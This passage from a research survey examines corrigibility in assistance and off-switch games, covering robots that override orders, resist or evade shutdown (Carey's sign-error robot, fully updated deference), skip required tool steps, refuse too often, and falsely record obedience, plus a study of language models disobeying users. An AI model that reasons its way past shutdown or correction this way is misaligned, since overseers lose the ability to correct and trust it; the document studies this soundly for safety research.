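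However, if an ordinary robot would rather defer to Harriet than act at once, a cautious one with the same belief would too. Deferring can only replace a payoff with 0, when Harriet vetoes the action. Her veto removes some of the worst losses along with some gains, and a cautious robot cares more about the losses. It therefore keeps deferring up to an error rate of about 2 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for the ordinary robot. But caution can make the robot switch itself off instead of asking, because Harriet might mistakenly say yes.

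A robot that lacks the information to pick one probability might instead use a set of them and rank each option by its lowest expected value. If such a robot knows only that Harriet's error rate is between 0 and 2 percent, it values deferring at 39.68, the figure for 2 percent, and books without asking. A robot with a precise estimate of 1 percent would value deferring at 40.09 and ask. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) describes a further problem called dilation, in which new evidence widens the agent's range of probabilities.

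If the human is perfectly reliable, neither departure from Good's assumptions makes deferring a worse choice than acting or switching off. Deferring then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is at least as good as either alternative whatever the value of U, so any sensible decision rule will rank it at least as high. The 2026 paper credits a similar result for perfect information to Schlee. The two departures can therefore worsen or ease the problem of misleading answers, but they don't create a separate problem.

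An agent can also avoid this difficulty by fixing its plan in advance and sticking to it after it learns more, as Campbell-Moore and Salow note for risk-weighted utility. That wouldn't help Harriet much, because the plan could be to make the booking no matter what she says.

Doubt about one's own reasoning is different, since it can matter even when the human never errs. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth imagines someone at a racetrack deciding whether to hear a charming stranger's tip before she bets. If she isn't sure that she will weigh the tip properly, it may be better to bet first, even though she could listen and ignore it. Good's proof requires her to be certain that she will update correctly, so always updating correctly isn't enough.

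Neth thinks a sensible AI system would not have that certainty. It is a physical system that can malfunction, and it can at best approximate exact updating, which is computationally intractable in general. Suppose Harriet is perfectly reliable, but Robbie assigns probability δ to drawing the wrong conclusion from her answer, booking after a "no" and dropping the plan after a "yes". With Neth's belief, asking and then deciding is worth 40.5 − 41δ. A 1.2 percent doubt about himself has the same effect as a 1.2 percent doubt about her. If her answer takes effect automatically, his interpretation of it no longer matters, and he defers.

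It is unclear how far any of this applies to real systems. Neth says that nothing in existing designs, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a decision rule like maximising expected utility. He is arguing against the claim that uncertainty makes deference provable, and a few counterexamples are enough for that.

### When the game has more than one round

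So far "stop" has meant both "don't do this" and "switch yourself off", which are the same in a game with one action and one round. Freedman and Gleave's essay *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* separates the two meanings. In its game, the robot chooses among several actions over many rounds and decides what to do after each reply, so the human can't force it to shut down.

In one example, the game lasts 100 rounds. Action a is worth −1 to the human and action b is worth 1, but the robot doesn't know either value. It proposes action a in the first round, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly concludes that action a isn't worth doing. If there were only one round, it would shut off and get 0. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing this round, and propose action b in the next. If she approves, action b can yield as much as 99 over the rest of the game.

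This robot has disobeyed a shutdown command without doubting the human's judgement. It believes what she told it about a and drops a, but it stays on because her answer contained no information about b.

Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without asking for a shutdown. If b is worth something, a rational human will say "wait". If she says "shut off" instead, the robot can infer that none of its other options is worth staying on for, so it has no incentive to resist.

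The repair works only if she chooses correctly between the two replies. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 1 percent chance that she said "shut off" when she should have said "wait", in which case b is worth 1 per round. Staying on to ask about b is then worth about 0.01 × 99, or roughly 1, while shutting down is worth 0. If b is bad, she can veto it too, and nothing is lost. Any doubt about her reply is therefore enough for the robot to override her, as long as she can reliably veto b and asking another question loses nothing, whereas in the one-shot game her error rate had to pass some threshold first.

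Longer games also mean longer plans and more mistakes, so Freedman and Gleave suggest asking her only about small, simple steps. A commenter on the essay objected that such steps aren't always easy to judge. Someone asked to approve the individual bits a robot sends over the internet wouldn't know what they were approving. One of the authors shared the concern and added that the right size of step is unclear. "Make paperclips" could be one step, but so could running a paperclip factory or bending a single piece of wire.

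### Asking takes effort

With small steps, the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether it should shut off every time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a couch cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner didn't want, but it would be practically useless.

A robot that counts the human's effort as a cost, like Robbie with a penalty for interrupting Harriet, sometimes acts without asking her, even if a "stop" would have changed its decision. It still shuts off if she tells it to. Freedman and Gleave aren't sure whether to call this corrigible. By the standard of the original game it isn't, since the robot acted without giving her the choice. Most people would probably still prefer this robot to the one with the mug.

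More recent models treat this as a question of how to use limited human attention. *The Oversight Game* (2025) is about when to apply oversight, and leaves out learning what the human wants. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assigns one penalty to the robot's question and another to the human's intervention. If the robot asks and the human trusts it, the only change is the penalty for asking. If she steps in and switches off a harmful action, the gain is the harm avoided minus both penalties.

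In that game each side knows something the other doesn't, so a question can carry information. If the robot asks only when it has seen signs of danger, the human can infer from the question that there is danger, which she couldn't do if it asked every time. Designers therefore have a reason to keep questions rare besides avoiding annoyance, because she can respond better when they are.

Freedman and Gleave's conclusion is fairly hopeful. The robots in their examples that fail to shut down mostly pause, wait for more information or fall back on cautious behaviour, and are unlikely to go ahead with the proposal that prompted the shutdown command. Freedman and Gleave suggest that corrigibility might therefore "fail gracefully", and that researchers should treat it as a matter of degree and try to work out how much is enough.

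The same commenter doubted that assistance games belong in any "near-corrigible" category. A robot in an assistance game lets people correct its beliefs about what they want, but not the deeper assumptions it uses to interpret them. The author replied that the claim covered only some of the behaviours in the essay, and that optimal robots might not always or even often behave that way.

That narrower claim seems right for the robot that stays on to propose b, because that robot accepts what the human said about a. It doesn't apply to a robot that discounts her answer, such as Neth's, which with a 2 percent error rate makes the booking Harriet has just refused.

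## What does obedience cost, and what does disobedience risk?

Neth's robot gains very little by overriding Harriet once, but a robot that takes orders every day could collect many such small gains, and it could learn from past orders which new ones are probably mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) calculates these gains and finds that an ideal robot does better than a blindly obedient one whenever the human makes mistakes. But a robot whose model leaves out things the human cares about can do worse than if it had followed orders.

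### Orders the robot can decline

In their model, the human gives an order in every round and the robot then chooses what to do. The order can be for any action, not just stopping, and the robot can disobey it.

As in the off-switch game, the human and the robot share one reward, in this case a weighted sum of an action's features. For a drive to work, the features might be travel time, tolls and scenery, and the weights are how much the human cares about each. The robot can see the features, but its only evidence about the weights is the human's orders. Milli and colleagues call the general version a supervision POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process, in which some facts are hidden. Most of their results are for a simpler version, in which the robot's action in one round does not affect the next.

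They use two measures:

- **Obedience** is the probability that the robot follows the order.
- The **autonomy advantage** is the expected reward of what the robot does, minus the expected reward of what the human ordered.

A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of zero. Obeying means taking the ordered action, so a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

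Theorem 1 is about an ideal robot with an accurate prior, an accurate model of how the human errs, and enough computing power. It averages over the reward weights that the human's orders leave open, giving more probable ones more influence, and picks the action with the highest average reward. On average, this robot never does worse than a blindly obedient one, because it can always follow the order and departs from it only when it expects another action to be better.

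By Theorem 3, the ideal robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. If she never errs, her latest order is the best action under every set of weights still possible, so it is also best on average. If she does err, the robot eventually knows her preferences well enough to recognize her mistaken orders, and it stops following them.

This is stricter than the off-switch game, in which the robot must accept all of the human's answers or none of them, and so tolerates some errors before it bypasses her. Here the robot can judge each order separately, so any steady rate of error eventually leads to some disobedience.

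Theorem 2 applies to any robot whose estimate converges to the true weights. The robot's autonomy advantage approaches its largest possible value, which is the gap in value between perfect orders and the orders the human actually gives. Its obedience approaches the probability that the human's order is the best one.

### Two roads to work

Suppose Harriet tells Robbie every morning whether to drive her by the river road or the hill road. She always prefers the same road, but Robbie doesn't know which, and one morning in five she mixes up the names. The road she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1. Blind obedience therefore earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 a day. (The example is not from the paper, but it follows the same rules.)

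Robbie starts with even odds on which road Harriet prefers. She is four times as likely to ask for the river road if she prefers it than if she prefers the hill road, so each order for the river road multiplies the odds that she prefers it by 4, and each order for the hill road divides them by 4. After four orders for the river road and one for the hill road, the odds are 4⁴/4, or 64 to 1. If the order for the hill road came last, Robbie ignores it, because he expects a payoff of 0.97 from the river road and −0.97 from the hill road.

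The table shows how this develops if Robbie follows the order whenever the odds are even. In the last column, Harriet gets the name right only 60 percent of the time.

| Day | Obedience (orders 80% right) | Autonomy advantage (80% right) | Autonomy advantage (60% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 81% | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 17 | 80% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
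| Long run | 80% | 0.40 | 0.80 |

In the long run Robbie earns nearly 1 a day instead of 0.6, and the 20 percent of orders he disobeys are the wrong ones. His eventual gain is larger with the less reliable Harriet, but he learns less from her orders, so it takes 17 days for that gain to overtake his gain with the more reliable one. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations.

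Real people may be closer to the last column. In the experiments behind *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who were familiar with remote robot operation supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and took over when they thought it was failing or making no progress. Their actions were better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections. But they tended to step in when the robot had in fact stalled, so the timing of a correction was informative even when the action they chose wasn't. *Q-OIL* therefore treats corrections as soft guidance.

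### A fact the robot can't represent

Now suppose that Harriet gave her fifth order, for the hill road, because she had heard that the river road was under water. Robbie's model assumes a fixed preference between the two roads and doesn't account for floods, so he calculates the same odds of 64 to 1 and drives into the flood. He expected to gain 1.94 by disobeying her, but if the flood swaps the values of the two roads, he loses 2.

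Whether Robbie should have been obedient all along depends on how often a hidden fact reverses her usual preference and how much is at stake when it does. Suppose he has learned that preference, it is reversed on a fraction q of days, and her orders are right 80 percent of the time whether or not it is reversed. His own choice then earns 1 − 2q a day and obedience earns 0.6, so he does better by disobeying as long as q is below 20 percent. If ten times as much is at stake on the days when her preference is reversed, that limit falls to 2.4 percent, or about one day in 41. At that rate Robbie would struggle to notice anything wrong, because her flood warnings look exactly like her usual mistakes.

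A change of mind has a similar effect. The weights in the model never change, so old orders count as much as new ones. After 50 days, the preferred road will typically be about 30 orders ahead. If Harriet's taste changes on day 51, the odds will take about 50 more days of orders to return to even. In that time, Robbie will lose about 80 compared with obeying her, after gaining only about 18 in the first 50 days.

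None of this contradicts Theorem 1, which assumes that the robot's model is accurate. Milli and colleagues think a robot's model of something as complex as human preferences will almost certainly be wrong, and they warn that the autonomy advantage can easily become "the rebellion regret".

### Giving her orders the benefit of the doubt

How much a wrong model matters depends partly on how the robot learns. Averaging over every possible set of weights takes too much computation in complex settings, so a practical robot needs a shortcut. One is maximum-likelihood estimation, in which the robot ignores any prior and picks the weights that would have made the human's orders most probable.

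Theorem 4 shows that this robot is especially obedient at the start. If the human is noisily rational, it follows her first order as long as some set of weights would make that order the best action. No robot that acts on an estimate of her weights is more obedient to the first order. (After a single order there is strictly no maximum, because larger weights always make the order look more probable, so Milli and colleagues put a cap on their size.)

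A prior can lead a robot to disobey a person's first order. Suppose Robbie begins with odds of 10 to 1 that Harriet prefers the hill road, and she first orders him to take the river road. Her order lowers the odds to 10 to 4, so he still takes the hill road. A maximum-likelihood Robbie uses only her order, so he takes the river road.

The same robot is also unaffected by a wrong β (Theorem 5). A noisily rational human's choices depend only on her weights divided by β, so strong preferences with a lot of noise produce the same orders as weak preferences with little noise. A robot that gets β wrong misjudges how much she cares overall, but it still ranks the actions correctly and so acts as it would with the right β.

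The ideal robot of Theorem 1 loses this protection because it weighs her orders against a prior. In the example with odds of 10 to 1, a Robbie who thought her orders were right 95 percent of the time would multiply the odds for the river road by 19 and obey. If he thought they were right 80 percent of the time, he would disobey. So a designer who underestimates people's reliability gets a less obedient robot, unless it uses maximum likelihood. But maximum likelihood protects only against misjudging the amount of noise. Milli and colleagues point out that people aren't really noisily rational, and a robot that assumes the wrong kind of error has no such guarantee.

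Even a perfectly rational human can be unable to correct a robot that misreads why she acts. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks. They have stacked two blocks, and each has one left. A low shape needs both remaining blocks beside the stack, while a tall shape needs one beside it and one on top.

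Suppose she wants the low shape and puts her block beside the stack. The robot assumes that she places blocks as if she were working alone. Someone who wanted the low shape would always make this move, and someone who wanted the tall one would make it half the time, so the robot doubles its odds for the low shape. If it initially gave the tall shape a probability above two thirds, the tall shape remains more likely, and the robot puts the last block on top. Her only other move is to put a block on top herself, which rules out the low shape, so in that case she can't get the shape she wants.

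Their remedy is for the robot to assume that she picks her move with its reaction in mind. If she had wanted the tall shape, she could have made that obvious by putting her block on top, so a block at the side must mean the low shape, whatever the robot believed before. They prove that this works in the block game in the limit as the human becomes fully rational. People who don't think about how the robot will react may not send such clear signals.

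### Too few features, or too many

Milli and colleagues used simulations to test robots with flawed models. The human chose among 10 actions, each with 10 random features, with β set to 2, and the robot used maximum likelihood. Some robots could see only a few of the features. Others had extra, irrelevant features in their model.

When the robot's model was missing features, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could be negative. A robot whose model had extra features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but its autonomy advantage stayed positive and still approached the maximum.

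Suppose a car models its passenger's preferences with a single feature, speed, whose weight can be positive or negative. The best speed is then always the fastest or the slowest available. If the passenger orders a moderate speed, no weight makes that order the single best choice, so the car ignores it, even if it is her first. Adding a feature for comfort or fuel would let the car make sense of the order. With more features, the robot has more ways to explain her orders, so it needs more of them before it can dismiss one as a mistake.

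Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of a more complex model. They show the size of these effects only in plots, so the figures here come from a rough calculation using the same settings. A robot that follows every order from this human gets about two thirds of the reward that perfect orders would earn. A robot that has learned everything it can from nine of the ten features gets about 95 percent, and with five of the ten it gets about 70 percent. So in the long run, the robot would have to miss roughly half of the features before following every order became the better policy.

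All ten features matter equally on average in these simulations, and none is like the flood, which rarely matters but matters enormously when it does. If the robot's model left out one such feature, the average result could be much less forgiving, as it was on the river road.

### Ten orders as a test

A robot that could tell when its model was too simple could fall back on obedience. The test that Milli and colleagues propose uses the fact that a maximum-likelihood robot follows any first order that it can make sense of. The robot goes through these steps:

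1. It obeys the first ten orders, whatever they are.
2. It takes each of the ten separately, as if it were the only order so far, estimates the weights from it, and checks whether it would have followed that order.
3. If the share it would have followed is close to 1, it starts acting on its own estimate. If not, it obeys for good.

(The paper describes this share as close to 1 when "undominated" orders are rare. It must mean dominated ones, which are the orders that no weights can explain.)

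In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when they weren't. On the way to work, Robbie would lose only about 2.3 in total from the ten obedient rounds, less than six days' worth of the eventual gain. More generally, a designer can have the robot obey blindly with a probability that shrinks over time, and the robot still reaches the full autonomy advantage in the end.

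But the test can only catch an order that makes no sense on its own. Robbie would pass every time, because an order for either road makes sense if she prefers that road, so the test would detect neither the flood nor a change in her taste. It would also miss a single missing feature in the simulations. With 10 actions and at least 9 random features, any action is the best under some set of weights, so a robot missing one feature always passes. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects more broadly that a system that handles only some kinds of misspecification will be incorrigible with respect to the others.

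Falling back on obedience also leaves the flaws in the robot's model uncorrected. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tries to repair the model by having a robot arm explain what it is unsure about and then ask for a demonstration. The study compares this with asking for a demonstration without context, and with first showing people what the robot would currently do.

Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models are better, but that in the long term they decide intelligently when to follow orders.

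### The price of extra uncertainty

A designer who wants a more deferential robot could also make it less certain how much the user values its action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this option in the off-switch game, with a designer building a robot for customers she hasn't met. She knows from market research how much customers in general value the robot's action, and each customer will give the robot a noisy hint of how much they value it themselves. The designer can program the robot to treat the hint as noisier than it is, so that the robot stays more uncertain and defers more readily.

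In the simulations in "The Off-Switch Game", the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty was accurate, meaning that its standard deviation matched the one from a correct Bayesian calculation. Uncertainty above that level further increased the robot's incentive to defer but reduced its value. The paper concludes that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

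The formula of Agrawal and colleagues gives the amount by which a designer must inflate the robot's uncertainty to get a given amount of deference. In the more confident hotel example, where μ is 40 and σ is 28.9, the robot doesn't consult a person with β = 20. To make it consult that person without changing μ, the designer would have to raise σ to 40. If 28.9 was accurate, each consultation then lowers the booking's expected value by the 2.6 calculated earlier, from 40 to about 37.4.

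That might be worthwhile, because the 2.6 is a loss only if the original belief was right, and the designer may doubt her market research. An accurate belief would include those doubts, so the best σ may be larger than one based on the data alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that when the robot has more actions to choose from, value falls more sharply as the designer increases the robot's incentive to defer. They expect oversight to become harder to encourage as AI systems make more complex decisions.

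An extreme case shows why. Suppose each possible action has a value to the customer that averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and she vetoes every bad proposal. A completely uncertain robot proposes an action at random, and a fully informed robot proposes the best one. If there is only one action, both robots propose it, and the average value to her after vetoes is 4.0. With the informed robot, the average rises to 6.8 for two actions and 15.4 for ten. With the uncertain robot it stays at 4.0, because in this game the customer can stop a bad proposal but can't ask for a better one.

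### Evidence since 2025

Later work has tested parts of this tradeoff, mostly in simulation. In *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025), a simulated robot receives commands of uncertain risk and can comply, refuse, ask for clarification or suggest something safer. A robot that always complied scored −105.0 on average, and 70.2 percent of the risky commands ended in harm. One that refused whenever its risk estimate passed a fixed threshold scored −65.2, and 25.8 percent of the risky commands ended in harm. A robot trained by reinforcement learning did best, scoring −44.1, with 0.5 percent of the risky commands ending in harm.

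Obedience did very badly here, partly because the scoring gave the robots a bonus for refusing risky commands. The trained robot also refused nearly twice as often as the one with the threshold, and about a fifth of its refusals weren't justified. When Kuzmenko and Shvai exposed trained robots to unfamiliar kinds of people and disturbed conditions, such as noisier risk readings, harm rose from under 2 percent to between 8 and 11 percent. The robots also refused more often, so they became both less obedient and less safe, much like the robots with missing features.

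An assistant can fail the human even if it is right every time it disobeys. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) models an assistant that can override harmful instructions over several steps. It describes "safety traps" in which the assistant avoids harm indefinitely but the human never reaches her goal.

Obedience can also be worth little when the human lacks a fact that the robot has. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* describes a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which makes the move worth −840. The operator can't see this. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a hazard and a 70 percent chance that the move is worth 430, so she expects a gain of 49 and would approve. If the robot asks and she says yes, asking has used up 100 in effort and the shelf still comes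 down. But if both treat a question as a warning, as described earlier, she will stop the robot. Averaged over all the cases that might arise, this shared understanding is worth 96 more per proposal than never asking. In this example, the robot needs a way to tell her what it knows more than it needs the freedom to disobey.

AI agents that run on language models can disobey in mundane ways. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes agents that skip a required step, for example by doing simple arithmetic themselves when their instructions say to use a calculator tool. If the answer is right, this saves time and looks like a small benefit of autonomy. But the developer may have had a reason for the step that the agent doesn't know, and developers lack clear ways to control how an agent weighs finishing the task against following the rules.

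In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) tested whether twelve language models would obey a user when disobeying could earn them more, using a marshmallow game of up to 15 turns. In one version, the user orders the model to take one marshmallow now, though it would get two by waiting until the end. In the other, the user orders it to wait until the end for three marshmallows, though by taking earlier it would get one for each remaining turn, up to 15. They use the first version to measure whether a user can exploit the model, and the second to measure whether a user can stop it.

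Seven models mostly followed both the order to take the marshmallow and the order to wait. An eighth would have done so too if it hadn't misunderstood the last turn. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini nearly always chose the higher payoff instead. When told to wait, Claude Opus 4.6 took the marshmallow in 19 of 20 trials, and in 11 of those it described the order as a test or an attempt at manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused every order to take the marshmallow and followed every order to wait.

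The last two models' behavior doesn't fit the calculation in Milli and colleagues' model, although it seems to combine the benefits of obedience and disobedience. Obeying the order to wait gives up as many as 12 marshmallows, while obeying the order to take gives up only one, so a robot that weighed payoffs against its trust in the user would be more likely to disobey the order to wait. The two models may be treating an order to hold back as special. But they waited in all 40 trials, so a model that always waits, regardless of orders, would get the same result. Running the game without any order would help tell these explanations apart. The marshmallows go to the model rather than the user, so the test shows how far an order can move a model from the higher payoff but doesn't measure how much a human loses when it obeys.

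## What happens when the robot is confident and wrong?

The flawed robots that Milli and colleagues simulated still learned something from the human's orders. But a programming mistake can leave a robot unable to learn the very thing it has wrong, no matter how many orders it receives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the problem of robots with wrong models to future work, and in 2017 Carey studied it using a game small enough to solve by hand.

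### One wrong sign

The robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ describes what she wants and is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only she knows θ, but she gives the robot an order before it chooses.

A robot with the right formula works out θ from her order, takes the risky action when θ is 0 and the safe one when θ is 1, and earns 1.5 on average. But 10 percent of the robots have a plus sign where the minus should be, so they calculate the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are higher than the safe action's value of 1, so these robots take the risky action whatever she orders.

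In half of those cases, or 5 percent of the total, θ is 1 and the human loses 50, which takes 2.5 off her average. Nobody can earn more than 2 in this game, so the other 95 percent of cases add at most 1.9. Her average is therefore negative whatever strategy she follows, and the best she can manage is −1.05. The result depends on the numbers Carey chose. If fewer than one robot in 17 had the error, her average could still be positive. A blindly obedient robot would earn her 1.5 even if it had the wrong sign.

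Carey then adds an off switch. The risky action now leads first to a state where the robot can still shut down, for a payoff of 0. When the faulty robot reaches that state and receives the order to shut down, it compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on, so the switch makes no difference.

Carey's robot ignores her order to shut down even though it assumes that she gives the best order at least 99 percent of the time and otherwise picks one at random. According to its faulty formula, shutting down is never the best thing for her, whether θ is 0 or 1, so the robot can only explain the order as one of her rare irrational choices.

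The robot is uncertain in the usual sense, since its belief about U has a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 26. If that belief were a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the robot would defer to a noisily rational human with β up to about 12. But the robot is certain that the action is good and unsure only how good, so any noise in the human's answers makes asking worse than acting.

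The earlier theorems don't rule this out, because they assume the robot draws correct conclusions from what it observes. Carey's faulty robot never gets closer to the truth, no matter how much evidence it collects. According to Carey, a wrong prior would cause the same problem, and a wrong discount rate (how much less the robot values later rewards) would cause related ones. In 2026, *The Veto Variable* still treats Carey's result as a limit on the whole approach.

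### A switch that ignores the robot's opinion

Carey's next robot may have the same sign error, but its designers have hard-wired it to shut down when told to. The human can now order the safe action first, then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one anyway. Nine robots in ten have the right formula and earn her 1, while the tenth shuts down and earns her 0, so the average is 0.9.

She can do better by ordering the risky action when θ is 0, since it then earns her 2 whichever robot she has. If she orders shutdown only when θ is 1, she gets 1.45 on average, compared with 1.5 if no robot had the sign error. So a switch that works regardless of the robot's opinion recovers nearly all the value lost to the error.

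But this only helps if the robot passes through the state where the switch works. The faulty robot will avoid that state if it can, because it assigns some probability to her ordering a shutdown and its formula counts any shutdown as a loss. The average is then negative again. Carey also tries rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown, but doesn't find a reward that reliably fixes the problem.

### Two actions under one label

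In Milli and colleagues' test, a robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model can explain the orders. The test was meant to catch robots that shouldn't rely on their own judgment, but Carey gives an example of a faulty robot that passes it perfectly.

In each round of the example, the human chooses between a better action and a worse one. The robot's software has merged the two into a single action, and whenever the robot chooses that action for itself, it performs the worse one. The human always orders the better action. The robot records each order as the merged action, predicts every order correctly, and concludes that its model is excellent. Once the trial period ends, it performs the worse action in every round.

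Suppose the two actions are "shut down" and "go on standby", and the software stores both as "stop". Each time Harriet orders a shutdown after the trial period, the robot will go on standby and record that it obeyed. This is worse than a missing feature because the robot can't detect the error. A car that models only speed will at least register an order for moderate speed as inconsistent with its model, but this robot checks its predictions using the same labels that caused the mistake. Anybody watching the robot would see the problem at once, but the test doesn't include an observer.

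### When there is nothing left to learn

A robot without any such bug can become confident by learning. Suppose Robbie is considering the hotel from the earlier examples, and his belief about how much Harriet would like it is normal, with mean 10 and standard deviation 28.9. Before proposing it, he reads Harriet's reviews of similar hotels. Each review gives him an estimate of how much she would like this hotel, with a typical error of also 28.9. The estimates average 10, so his mean stays at 10, but after n reviews his variance σ² has fallen to 833/(n + 1).

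According to Agrawal and colleagues' formula, the robot defers to a human only if her β, which measures how noisy her choices are, is at most σ²/(2μ). Here that limit is 41.7/(n + 1), where n is the number of reviews. If Harriet's β is 10, the robot defers to her after three reviews but not after four.

It also becomes harder for her to change his mind. Each "stop" multiplies his belief by 1/(1 + exp(U/β)), which is the same as exp(−U/2β) divided by a term that treats gains and losses alike. If he treats her mistakes as independent, it therefore takes 2βμ/σ² stops in a row to bring his estimate down to zero. (With one stop, this is the boundary of Agrawal and colleagues again.) For a Harriet with β = 10, the numbers are:

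| Reviews read | Largest β that Robbie defers to | Stops in a row needed to bring his estimate to zero or below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 2 |
| 9 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 99 | 0.42 | 24 |
| 999 | 0.04 | 240 |

As the robot becomes more certain, any fixed amount of noise in the human's choices will eventually be enough to make it stop deferring, unless its mean estimate of the action's value also goes to zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has pressed this objection against assistance games under the name "the problem of fully updated deference": a robot that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it can.

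Yudkowsky adds that the trouble starts before the robot has finished learning. The blogger Scott Alexander explains why in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), using a robot with three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which rules out the blue ones. If the robot picks one of the other two, it has a 50 percent chance of being right, and if it makes a mixture, it gets half the value for certain. If it lets itself be switched off, the humans will pursue what they really want, and the robot does better to let them as long as they would achieve more than half of what it could. With a hundred thousand theories left instead of two, they would only have to achieve more than 0.001 percent.

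So far this supports the off-switch game. But the robot could also refuse to shut down, find out which theory is right, and then act on it. This option is worth everything the robot could achieve, minus whatever is lost in finding out. Shutting down compares well only if the humans would do about as well without the robot. The incentive is the same as for disabling the switch to read Harriet's old reviews, except that here the robot expects to learn everything.

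The humans might do well, since people who have switched off one robot will probably build a better one. But the first robot judges their results by its own list of three theories, and if all three are wrong, it will see a better robot as a failure.

MIRI's later restatement in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes an AI that works out where its learning would end up and then ignores the "frantically waving humans" who say they made mistakes along the way.

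### Russell's answers

Russell replied to the argument, and Alexander printed the exchange. Russell argues that any action can take the place of the hotel booking in the off-switch game, including "do nothing and keep observing". A robot that would like to stay on and learn should therefore propose this to the human and let her refuse, unless it is already certain of her answer. Russell also asks what the issue is if observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

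This works if the human is rational and the robot thinks that staying on might do some harm, such as using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. But if the human's answers are noisy and the robot is nearly sure that observing is harmless, it will observe without asking, for the same reason that Robbie books without asking. The robot's later actions matter more. Watching people for a month harms nobody, but the robot may then act on wrong conclusions.

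Russell also objects that Yudkowsky's robot is completely certain of something terrible. He argues that this could only happen if its designers gave it a prior that assigned zero probability to everything except people wanting the universe filled with paperclips in one of three colors. A sensible robot would start with a weak prior, converge gradually, and act cautiously while it had more to learn. Yudkowsky answers that a robot can stop exploring before it is certain, as long as it expects that no evidence worth collecting will settle its remaining doubts. It can predict when this will happen and protect itself in advance.

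Yudkowsky is right about how such a robot would reason. The forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* makes the point more generally. An agent that expects to learn nothing more acts on the average of the utility functions it still considers possible. Its caution therefore comes from expecting to learn more, and that expectation eventually runs out. The post concludes that by then the agent needs a fairly good understanding of what people want.

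Alexander doesn't side with either Russell or Yudkowsky. He thinks Yudkowsky's arguments make sense if the robot could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct, and Russell's make sense if it couldn't.

### Does a robot that has learned correctly need to defer?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doesn't find fully updated deference very compelling. In a comment on *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, he writes that a robot that had really learned what people want would be "aligned but not corrigible". It would prevent people from shutting it down, which seems fine to him because it would be doing the right thing.

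The hotel example supports him, provided the reviews are accurate. If the booking is worth 10 to Harriet and β is 10, she would wrongly veto it 27 percent of the time, so asking her would lose 2.7 on average. So after enough reviews, Robbie has good reason to stop asking.

Now suppose that Harriet, out of kindness, overstates her enjoyment by 20 in each review, and the booking is really worth −10. Robbie reads the same reviews, so his confidence and every number in the table stay the same. Each booking he makes without asking now loses 10. Harriet would give the right answer 73 percent of the time, so asking would have limited the average loss to 2.7. At that rate, after 99 reviews it would take about 52 of her answers for the stops to outnumber the go-aheads by 24, but Robbie won't get those answers because he has stopped asking.

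Shah worries about cases like these. He thinks it is hard to write a prior that is guaranteed to include the truth, and he cites Carey's paper for this. He also thinks it is hard to interpret observations correctly as evidence of what people want, because the designer chooses the rule connecting the two and that rule is not a fact about the world. Robbie's case is an example of the second problem. His prior allowed for a booking worth −10, but he missed it because he misread the reviews.

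A designer who suspected that people write flattering reviews could fix this. Suppose Robbie allows for an unknown bias in the reviews, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20. Then his uncertainty about this hotel stays above about 16 however many reviews he reads, and he will defer to anyone with a β of up to 13.5. He keeps asking Harriet because only she can settle the remaining doubt. This seems like a promising way to keep a robot deferential without making it less certain than it ought to be, although it works only for biases that somebody has thought of.

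Russell also considers a prior that leaves out the true utility function but includes one that is only 0.1 percent different. If a robot that maximizes this function gives people 99.9 percent of what they could have had, he argues, that is probably still much better than they would manage unaided. Alexander's original post had already noted that a robot with a 0.1 percent error would still resist being switched off. Yudkowsky replies that he expects the result to be so much further from human values that it would destroy everything people care about. He doesn't prove this in the exchange, and Russell doesn't show that a designer can get within 0.1 percent.

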